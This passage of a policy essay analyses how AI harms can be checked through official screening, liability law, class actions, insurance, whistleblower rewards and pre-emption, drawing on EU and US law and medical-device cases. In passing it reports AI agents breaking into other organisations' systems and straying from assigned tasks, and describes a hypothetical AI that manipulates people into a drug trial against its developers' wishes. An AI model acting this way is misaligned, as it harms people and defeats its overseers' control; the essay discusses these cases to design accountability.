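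In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal legislation that would make much of this screening compulsory. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding overly broad powers. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue, according to Quartz (2026).

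In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, and control over the pace of frontier development generally. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training as well as releases. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

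Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already raised a related concern about Amodei's earlier proposals. Karpf supports regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to control.

The objection has some force. Suppose Anthropic is 60 days ahead of a rival. If both must wait 60 days before using their new models for research, Anthropic keeps its lead and spends less on staying ahead. The cost of audits and reports also burdens a small company more than a large one. The R Street Institute, which opposes most such rules, includes New York's RAISE Act in a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy and complains of "mountains of paperwork".

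But a legislature can limit these effects by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, and by giving companies no say in choosing evaluators. A catastrophe that nobody can sue over in time also needs an official check, whatever Amodei's motives and even if his company would benefit. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument against letting Anthropic write the details of the screening than against examining its models.

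Trump prefers companies to police themselves. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The first two layers have limited independence because the company employs the people in them, and the accord creates no legal duty to act on the findings of any of the four.

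Congress may still require some of these checks. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

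### What a safety review leaves out

Even a well-staffed review with fair appeals would not compensate injured people, and Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* identifies other gaps. Risk regulators tend to assume that a technology will be used and ask only how to make it safer. An examiner can tell a police force how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes, but many residents may object to the system even if it makes none.

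Kaminski also found that such regimes give the public few ways to take part. Decisions about how much risk to accept then look technical, although they involve choices about who bears the risk and who benefits. In the 40-model example, the regulator must weigh a delayed product against a possible catastrophe. Cyber experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone black out a city, but they have no special authority to decide how much blackout risk residents should accept in return for better software. The federal framework gives those residents no way to object.

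## Creating challengers where none exist

Legislatures can create challengers for harms that have none. They can require companies to tell people about AI decisions and hand over evidence, make small claims worth bringing, grant new rights to sue, and ensure that companies can pay damages. Each measure removes only one or two obstacles, so it creates a challenger only if no others remain.

### Telling people that AI was involved

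Rejected job applicants can't complain about hiring software unless they know it ranked them. The AI Act will require employers that use high-risk hiring software to tell applicants, but a July 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2027.

New York City has enforced a similar law since 2023. An employer that uses automated hiring software must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit and only 13 had published a notice. The law applies only if the software plays a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether it does, so outsiders could not tell whether an employer that had published neither was breaking the law. A duty to notify everyone the software scores would leave employers less room to exempt themselves.

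Even a proper notice leaves the applicant without the other applicants' scores, which she would need to prove bias.

### Evidence and presumptions in the new EU law

People injured by software in Europe will soon find it easier to prove their case. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless.

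Suppose a young man has a psychiatric breakdown after months of conversations with a chatbot. He sues the company and shows the court his chat log, which makes his claim plausible. The court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm, or if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned.

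Once he has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused his breakdown if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. If the technology is still too complex for him to prove his case, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This helps most in countries such as Germany, where a claimant normally has to convince the judge fully. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

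A presumption of causation can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Vioxx caused about half of the 46 illnesses among patients who took it in the clinical trial that ended its sale. Under a presumption, all 46 patients might have won compensation, and Merck would have paid for about twice the harm it did. A court might instead have accepted the 52% chance that an illness had another cause as a rebuttal, which would have left the patients with nothing.

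The directive also lets people who cannot reach a foreign manufacturer sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable itself if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of private data. According to the directive's introductory text, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not help the accountant, the job applicants or the shopping agent's users.

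A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, which even their developers do not fully understand. But the introductory text states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the two.

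National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by late summer, twelve with drafts, seven in the early stages and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*). In countries without a new law, injured people generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

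The national laws may also differ. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden planned to make the presumptions easier to obtain, and that Finland would not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge.

#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped the job applicants. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases in which national law requires proof of fault, including discrimination cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

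The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said in an interview that several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, saw gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks from AI agents. By late October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

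Virkkunen may be right about prevention, but the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged.

### Suing as a group

A class action makes small claims worth bringing, but in the United States the claimants must share a legal or factual question that one trial can answer. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused Wal-Mart of paying and promoting them less than men. The Supreme Court did not let them sue together, mainly because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If one AI model had made those decisions, the women could have shared the question of whether it discriminated against them.

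AI can also make class actions harder. Users of a shopping agent that adds the same hidden commission to every purchase have the same complaint, but if the agent tells each user something different and steers them towards different products, a court may find that every case needs its own trial. Making the developer liable for the agent's design, instead of for each misleading conversation, would give users a shared issue to sue over.

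A group can sometimes prove a harm that no member could prove alone. In the earlier example of a biased bank, 60 of 460 rejected applicants should have received loans, but nobody could tell which 60. If each missed loan cost an applicant $5,000, a court could order the bank to pay $300,000 and divide it among all 460, about $650 each. The bank would pay for exactly the harm it did, though most of the money would go to people who would have been rejected anyway. After *TransUnion*, federal courts might not allow such an award.

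#### Groups that exist only in a model's predictions

European law lets approved organisations sue for groups of consumers, but some groups are hard to represent. A model might label people "susceptible to compulsive spending" so that a company can show them more advertisements. These people do not know they are in the group, and its membership may change daily. The blog Transformative Private Law argues that none of three EU laws adequately covers such groups. The AI Act recognises harm to groups but gives them no special right to compensation. Data protection law ties compensation to identifiable people who authorise somebody to claim for them. The law on collective lawsuits covers only consumers, which leaves out workers, students and welfare recipients whom a model has scored.

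An organisation can more easily get a court order to stop the labelling, because it does not have to identify anyone. But if the order is the only remedy, the company keeps what it had already earned.

Transformative Private Law suggests including people in a group claim automatically unless they opt out, and paying claimants by category. It also proposes accepting online expressions of support as evidence that an organisation represents the group. In a Dutch case against Oracle and Salesforce, the court counted "likes" on a web page. None of these ideas identifies who was in the group, so a legislature would also need to require companies to record whom their models labelled.

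### Fixed damages: the Illinois experience

Class actions still require proof of what each victim lost. Illinois avoided this problem with its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which bars companies from collecting fingerprints or face scans without written consent and lets victims claim $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that victims need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

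This made a barely noticeable harm very expensive. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognised faces in users' photos, and about 1.6 million people received just under $400 each. It shut down the software later in 2021, though public criticism had also been growing. Fixed damages could not help when the company had too little money to pay them. Claimants against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of face photos from the internet, accepted a 23% share of the company's value instead of cash.

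The law could also lead to absurd damages. Employees of the restaurant chain White Castle had to scan a finger to see their pay slips. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe some 9,500 employees more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment for repeated scans, which would reduce White Castle's maximum to $47.5 million.

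The dilution factor is a better basis for the amount. Suppose the shopping agent costs five million users $2 each, and the chance of a class action is 30%. For the developer to expect to pay the full $10 million, each user's damages should be $2 divided by 0.3, or about $6.70. At Illinois's $1,000 each, damages would total $5 billion, 500 times the harm, which might deter developers from offering shopping agents at all.

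### Rewards for insiders

The person who knows most about a harm may not have suffered from it. The US False Claims Act lets someone who knows about fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. As with the 180-day reward for generic drug makers, only the first to act can claim this share. These lawsuits recovered about $2.4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year.

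Claimants under the Act also have standing. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that they can sue over the government's injury because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. A legislature could try the same approach for AI safety duties, and few other devices can produce a challenger before a model's release. An engineer who knew that her employer had faked a test of whether its model could help attack power grids could sue at that stage, when no resident could.

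The reward would have to be large. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but pays them nothing, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A reward of a quarter of that penalty would be $250,000, which is probably too little for a senior engineer who might never work at a frontier developer again.

### New rights to sue

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order and claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Bereaved parents can therefore point to a definite duty instead of arguing about what a careful company would have done, though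 they must still show that breaking the duty caused the injury.

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would go further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money. Foreign developers would need an American agent to receive court papers. If the company had obeyed it, such a rule would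 have made it easier for the 17-year-old who sued a nudification company in the British Virgin Islands to start the case.

People who never used an AI product may have no contract with anyone responsible for it. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. The customer who lost a place in a fitness class to somebody else's agent is one such party, though the place would still not be worth a lawsuit.

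Six days earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had proposed civil and criminal liability for companies whose agents hack other systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

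### Compulsory insurance

A right to sue is worth little against a company that cannot pay. The start-up with $5 million, for example, could not cover the $300 million explosion its AI controller might cause at a chemical plant. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a safety device would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Without insurance, the device would cut the start-up's expected losses by only $4,500 a year, because the start-up cannot lose more than $5 million. If the law required insurance for the full $300 million and the insurer charged according to risk, the device would cut the start-up's premiums by $270,000 a year.

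The insurer can charge this way only if it knows how well the device works. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but AI insurers have few such records. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that private insurance works best when insurers can identify victims and measure losses. Large insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. For larger risks, such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to cover losses above what private insurers will accept. Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover such losses for private AI companies whose products may not clearly benefit the public.

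Regulators would also have to decide how much insurance each developer needs. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that they would first have to estimate the greatest harm a system is likely to cause. Estimating that for a frontier model would require testing what it can do, so compulsory insurance would need much of the same work as screening.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

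The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law under which victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove a defect or negligence. The law would cover general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would be liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals could be reached in one event or over any 12-month period, so 100 separate deaths caused by a chatbot within a year would meet the threshold.

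Victims could sue together, and developers could not send them to private arbitration or use contracts to pass the cost on to customers. A developer that released its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies ordinary product liability to AI models.

This would make it much easier to prove a claim after a blackout, but it would not raise the limit on what a developer can pay. The $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier illustration would still be 10 times as likely as the ideal.

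### Damages for near misses

Weil would also hold frontier developers strictly liable, but he deals differently with the limit on what they can pay. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. They could claim compensation for their injuries, but the incident also shows that the system will deceive people against its developers' wishes, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

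The necessary damages follow from the earlier illustration. With ideal care, a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 million. Since the developer can pay only $100 billion, lawsuits after the catastrophe can make it bear at most $1 million of this. Punitive damages for near misses have to supply the other $9 million. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, and the right award is $900 million:

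0.01 × $900 million = $9 million

In general, the award equals the part of the loss the developer could not pay ($900 billion) divided by the number of near misses that end in a judgment for every catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Share that end in a judgment | Award needed for each | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | $900 million | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $90 billion | Barely |
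| 10 | All | $90 billion | Barely |
| 10 | 1 in 5 | $450 billion | No |

Weil accepts that his proposal is unlikely to work if there are only about ten near misses per catastrophe, and says approval regulation might then be needed as a backstop. But the share of near misses that end in a judgment matters just as much, and the record so far is poor. OpenAI has allegedly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has not sued, and neither of the two lawsuits that others have filed over the breach seeks compensation for it.

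A possible award of $900 million might well have changed Hugging Face's mind. It would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported its agents' part in the attack, which it might not have done if it had faced such an award. Weil's proposal therefore needs a strict duty to report incidents. Developers might also settle quickly and quietly. A victim who lost $1 million would be tempted to accept $50 million, and the developer would then pay only a small part of the intended penalty.

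American courts would need new law too. They usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a victim lost $10 million, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $100 million, far less than $900 million. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would make the award wrong by the same factor.

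The proposal suits dangers that often cause minor accidents first, such as agents that break into other companies' systems. It is much weaker for biological weapons. Somebody who uses a model to design a virus and fails in the laboratory has injured nobody, so nobody has grounds to sue.

### Lawsuits over trifles

Paying people to enforce the law may attract the wrong cases. Goldberg and Hansen warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025) that lawyers will sue over technical violations that hurt no one and settle for money that mostly benefits them. Goldberg and Hansen would reserve private lawsuits for people with real injuries.

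Evidence for this comes from outside AI. Since 2004, California has let employees sue for penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks labour law. A state agency reviewed 1,546 settlements and gave about three-quarters a fail or a marginal pass because they did not protect the employees and the state well enough. White Castle's potential $17 billion bill also shows that fixed damages can far exceed any real injury.

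But a diffuse harm looks trivial in any single case. Each user of the shopping agent lost only $2, and a rule that let people sue only over serious injuries would let the company keep the $10 million. Legislatures can limit abuse in other ways.

A cap on penalties works best if it depends on total harm rather than the number of violations, since a company can repeat a harmless mistake millions of times. In 2024, California instead limited penalties to 15% of the usual amount for employers that had already taken reasonable steps to obey the law.

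A notice period gives the company time to correct a violation. The Clean Air Act, under which the NAACP sued xAI, generally requires 60 days' notice. But a company could break the law until somebody complains and then stop without paying. If the shopping agent's developer could avoid a lawsuit by ending the overcharges, it would still have gained from them, so it should also have to refund its users.

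Officials who screen cases can remove weak ones early. Whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act start in secret while the Justice Department investigates. The department can take over a case, leave it to the whistleblower or ask the court to dismiss it. It takes over only a minority of cases, but those have produced most of the money recovered, which suggests that officials can usually recognise the strong ones.

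Officials may also have their own reasons to block a case, as when the federal government tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit against a company whose model the armed forces use. A legislature that adds a gatekeeper for AI cases should therefore require officials to give reasons for stopping a case and let a court review those reasons.

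## Fitting official approval and lawsuits together

A legislature that creates both official reviews and a right to sue must decide how passing a review affects a later lawsuit. Suppose a model passes a federal test of its hacking ability, and a year later a teenager dies after months of conversations with it. The parents sue, and the developer shows the court the certificate from that test. The law could require the court to dismiss the case, let the jury treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took care, or give the certificate no effect.

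### *Riegel* and *Wyeth*

American law treats medical devices and medicines differently. The Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review of devices. According to the Justice Department's brief in the case, the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application.

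A 1976 statute bars states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on medical devices if those requirements differ from the federal ones or add to them. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the duties a jury enforces also count as requirements, so Riegel could not sue over a design the FDA had approved. Lawyers call this pre-emption, the rule that a higher law or an official approval displaces other laws or lawsuits. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) quotes the Court's reasoning that a state rule making catheters "safer, but hence less effective" would disrupt the federal scheme.

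The bar on lawsuits has limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that patients can still sue a company for breaking FDA rules. Most new high-risk devices also reach the market through a lighter review, which mainly checks whether they resemble an existing product and does not bar lawsuits in the same way.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Diana Levine could keep the damages she had won from the maker of the nausea drug Phenergan. A clinician had injected the drug directly into her vein, some of it entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but not specifically about direct injection, which is much riskier than a drip. The Court reasoned that Congress had written no pre-emption clause for prescription drugs and that the company could have strengthened its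 warning without waiting for the FDA.

The trial judge in Levine's case had applied the middle rule. He told the jury that it could consider the company's compliance with FDA requirements, but that complying did not prove the warning was adequate. That was sensible in this case because the trial court found that the FDA had paid "no more than passing attention" to direct injection, despite at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

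Small legal differences can decide whether a patient has a claim. In 2011 the Court barred similar lawsuits over generic drugs, whose makers must copy the brand's label. A dissenting justice, quoted in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2013), objected that a patient's right to a remedy now depended on the "happenstance" of whether her pharmacist had supplied the brand-name drug or a generic.

The *Riegel* rule has since spread. In June 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that people cannot sue over a missing cancer warning on a pesticide if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the label without one (Hjelmaas (2026), *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). A lawyer arguing against Monsanto had pointed out that the EPA gets less rigorous data than the FDA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup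 cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to reach other products with similar statutes, including cosmetics and some foods. Legislators writing an AI law should therefore expect the word "requirements" to bar lawsuits unless they state otherwise.

### What happened to safety and innovation

Research on medical devices suggests that lawsuits delay new products but make them safer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation typically lasted about seven years, during which a company was about 40% less likely to seek clearance for a new device of the same type. Its rate of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and its patenting did not slow. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices introduced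 during and after the litigation, but this is an imperfect measure of safety because there were no data on how many patients used each device.

After *Riegel*, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell compared with lawsuits over high-risk devices that had passed the lighter review. Together these findings suggest that the bar on lawsuits spared companies some delay and removed some pressure to make devices safer.

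Companies also seem to have responded to the immunity itself. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals rose for high-risk device types relative to low-risk ones. This could mean that the FDA examined more dangerous products closely, or that companies sold more of them because they no longer feared lawsuits. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors.

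*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied the opposite change. When the FDA moved some moderate-risk devices into its lowest-risk category, their makers no longer needed clearance but lost the legal protection that came with it. Serious incidents fell, mostly at large companies, which have more to lose in court. In a later round of deregulation, when the protection had already gone, safety did not detectably change. This supports the idea that liability caused the earlier improvement.

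The evidence is weaker for more dangerous products. When the FDA moved devices from its strictest category to the middle one, Rogers found a rise in serious incidents that was not statistically significant. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the equivalent results in an earlier version mixed and somewhat noisy. None of this shows that an authority could safely replace a review of frontier models with lawsuits.

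### Immunity and pre-emption in AI bills

Some American lawmakers want to offer AI developers immunity in return for openness or audits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines two such bills. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when licensed professionals such as doctors use them. California's SB 813 would give developers a defence in court if they passed a private audit.

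Two federal draft bills from 2026 deal mainly with who makes the rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports on a draft by a bipartisan pair of House members.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Effect on lawsuits or state law | Position |
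|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish and update details of training data, limits and known failures | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless the developer was reckless or fraudulent | Introduced in 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| California SB 813 | Pass an audit by a private body that the state has chartered | A defence against claims for injury or property damage | Still a bill in August 2025; its legislative session ended in November 2026 |
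| Blackburn's Trump America AI Act | Join federal evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day | Creates new liability and displaces some conflicting state laws, but keeps generally applicable law | A discussion draft, not formally introduced by March 20, 2026 |
| House draft | Address and disclose catastrophic risks, if it is a large developer | Blocks state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Released as a draft |

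Blackburn's draft expressly preserves common law, the judge-made rules on which most injury claims rest. The House draft's wording would probably preserve ordinary negligence claims too, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI. But the House draft could suspend state safety laws such as California's SB 53, and perhaps the outside audits that Illinois requires. Developers would then face less checking, unless federal law required similar audits.

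### The case for immunity and the case against

Immunity from lawsuits gives developers a reason to submit to a voluntary review. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million in lawsuits, including $5 million from hacking claims, and a review would cost it $20 million. The review would be worth its cost if it brought immunity from all the lawsuits, but not if it brought immunity only from the hacking claims.

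Supporters of pre-emption also value certainty, because a company that has met one national standard can plan its products without wondering what a jury in another state will demand. Experts can weigh a product's benefits to everyone against its dangers, whereas a jury sees the injured person but not the people the product helped.

But if the review covered only hacking, the parents of the dead teenager would lose their case because the review had found the model bad at hacking, even though nobody had examined how it talks to a suicidal child. The developer would also have less reason to fix a danger it discovered after the review, since the victims could not sue over it.

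Developers may choose lenient auditors, and Haykel also warns that a private audit can become obsolete within months. California's attorney general could revoke an auditing body's charter, but might lack the expertise to recognise when the body's methods were out of date.

The RISE Act has a different weakness. A patient harmed by an AI system's error could still sue the doctor who relied on the system, but the doctor cannot retrain the model. Haykel notes that developers can often prevent errors more cheaply than users can, which is a reason to leave at least part of the liability with developers.

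A legislature can avoid much of this trade by making the review compulsory, as Blackburn's draft would. It then doesn't need to offer developers immunity from unrelated claims to get them to participate. It can still have courts give some weight to a passed review, for the sake of accuracy.

### Protection only for what the review tested

A narrower rule would protect a developer only against claims over the harm examiners tested for, and only if the developer told them everything relevant it knew. Levine would still have won under this rule, because the FDA had barely considered direct injection. The teenager's parents could also sue.

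The pass should count only for the tested danger, as the earlier example with 40 models shows. Passing the test cut the chance that a model was dangerous from 5% to about 0.6%, so a pass is good evidence about that danger. If the test has no bearing on another danger, the chance of that other danger stays at 5%, and the certificate should carry no weight on it.

Deciding what counts as the same harm is harder. Suppose a model passed a test of hacking skill that did not cover unprompted attacks, and one of its agents then broke into a company's servers unasked. The certificate should therefore list the examiners' questions and the test conditions so that a court can compare them with what happened. A large change to the model should suspend the protection until examiners have tested the new version.

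The disclosure condition also needs careful drafting. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not use state law to sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because policing such deception was the agency's job. An AI statute would have to let courts examine whether a developer's disclosure was complete, and it should make the developer prove that it was, since the developer has the records.

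Even with these conditions, a complete bar on lawsuits seems too strong. The theoretical case for using both methods depends on lawsuits pushing the more dangerous companies beyond the minimum standard, and a bar would remove that push for the harms the authority considered worth testing. It would be better for courts to presume that a developer that passed the tests took enough care with the tested danger, and to let the victim rebut this with evidence that the developer later learned of a problem or could easily have done more.

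This would give developers less certainty than *Riegel* gives device makers, and some trials would become arguments about what the examiners had tested. *Riegel* did not prevent such arguments either. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that lower courts disagreed about which claims merely enforce federal rules and therefore survive.

Haykel suggests other limited shields. A legislature could cap damages for developers that pass an audit, which would preserve some deterrence. It could also limit immunity to claims by customers who chose the product, and leave bystanders free to sue. The second idea suits business customers that can negotiate over risk, but it is a poor fit for a teenager who clicked "accept" on the terms.

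### How each method can inform the other

Published test results help victims prove two of the hardest points in their lawsuits, that the developer knew of the danger and that it was careless. A result showing that a chatbot often encouraged self-harm would be evidence that its developer knew. Results from several developers would show a court what a careful company can achieve, a standard that negligence cases against AI companies now lack.

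The FDA has inadvertently shown that publishing incident reports affects the likelihood of lawsuits. It normally puts reports of device problems in a public database, but between 1999 and 2019 it let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file summaries that it kept from the public. These covered 5.8 million incidents. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while additional hidden reports did not.

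Regulators also learn from lawsuits. *Preemption and Regulatory Failure* recounts that lawsuits exposed the device failures that led Congress to pass the 1976 statute. Breyer (2009) agreed in *Wyeth v. Levine* that lawsuits can help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards". For AI, the authority needs the evidence itself, so a legislature could require developers to send it incident reports, the safety documents they hand over in lawsuits, and the terms of settlements, even when these are kept from the public. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, gives examiners a reason to test whether agents leave their assigned task to look for answers elsewhere.

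Sharing evidence can discourage companies from producing it. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because a court might treat the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring the main tests, so that a developer cannot avoid bad results by skipping them. They can also bar claimants from using a safety improvement as proof of an earlier defect, while still allowing evidence of what the developer knew at the time.

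### Moving a harm from one method to the other

An authority will assign some harms to the wrong method, and the right method for others will change as products and evidence change. It could keep a public register that lists each harm, the method used for it, the answers to the seven questions and the date of the next review. Three signs would justify an earlier review, but each has an innocent explanation that the authority has to rule out.

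| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | The harm is rare | Audit a random sample of products or decisions |
| Lawsuits end in secret settlements | The families want privacy | Read the settlements and the evidence behind them |
| Official reviews find nothing | The products are safe | Give examiners some models with known faults and see whether they find them |

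If audits of hiring software found widespread bias but no applicant had sued, the authority should take over the search for bias. A lack of lawsuits would be no cause for concern if the audits found little bias.

An authority should not abandon a check for rare catastrophes merely because the check has found nothing for a few years. In the earlier calculation, a check was worthwhile when one frontier model in 100 was dangerous and the check caught 60% of dangerous models. Such a check would still have about a 55% chance of finding nothing in 100 reviews (0.994 to the hundredth power), which would take two and a half years at 40 models a year.

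Replacing official screening of a harm with lawsuits makes more sense once the product is well understood. Rogers found that early deregulation of devices can raise risk because companies are still discovering how a product fails. For AI, the authority should also confirm that victims can notice the harm and that companies have enough money or insurance to pay for it. Any legal protection from the official review should end the day the review does. Otherwise neither examiners nor victims would be checking the product.

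A fixed review date keeps the decision from being put off. The FDA took nearly a decade to move some contact lenses to a less strict regulatory category, largely because it depended on manufacturers' confidential data. For AI, a review every two years seems reasonable, with an emergency procedure for adding a check after a serious incident. An emergency check should expire after, say, six months unless the authority justifies keeping it.

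The examiners should supply evidence but not make the final decision, since they may lose their jobs if a check ends. A separate panel within the authority could decide after public comment and publish its reasons, and courts could review its decisions. Developers will petition the panel to drop checks, so victims' groups and independent researchers need the same right to ask for new ones.

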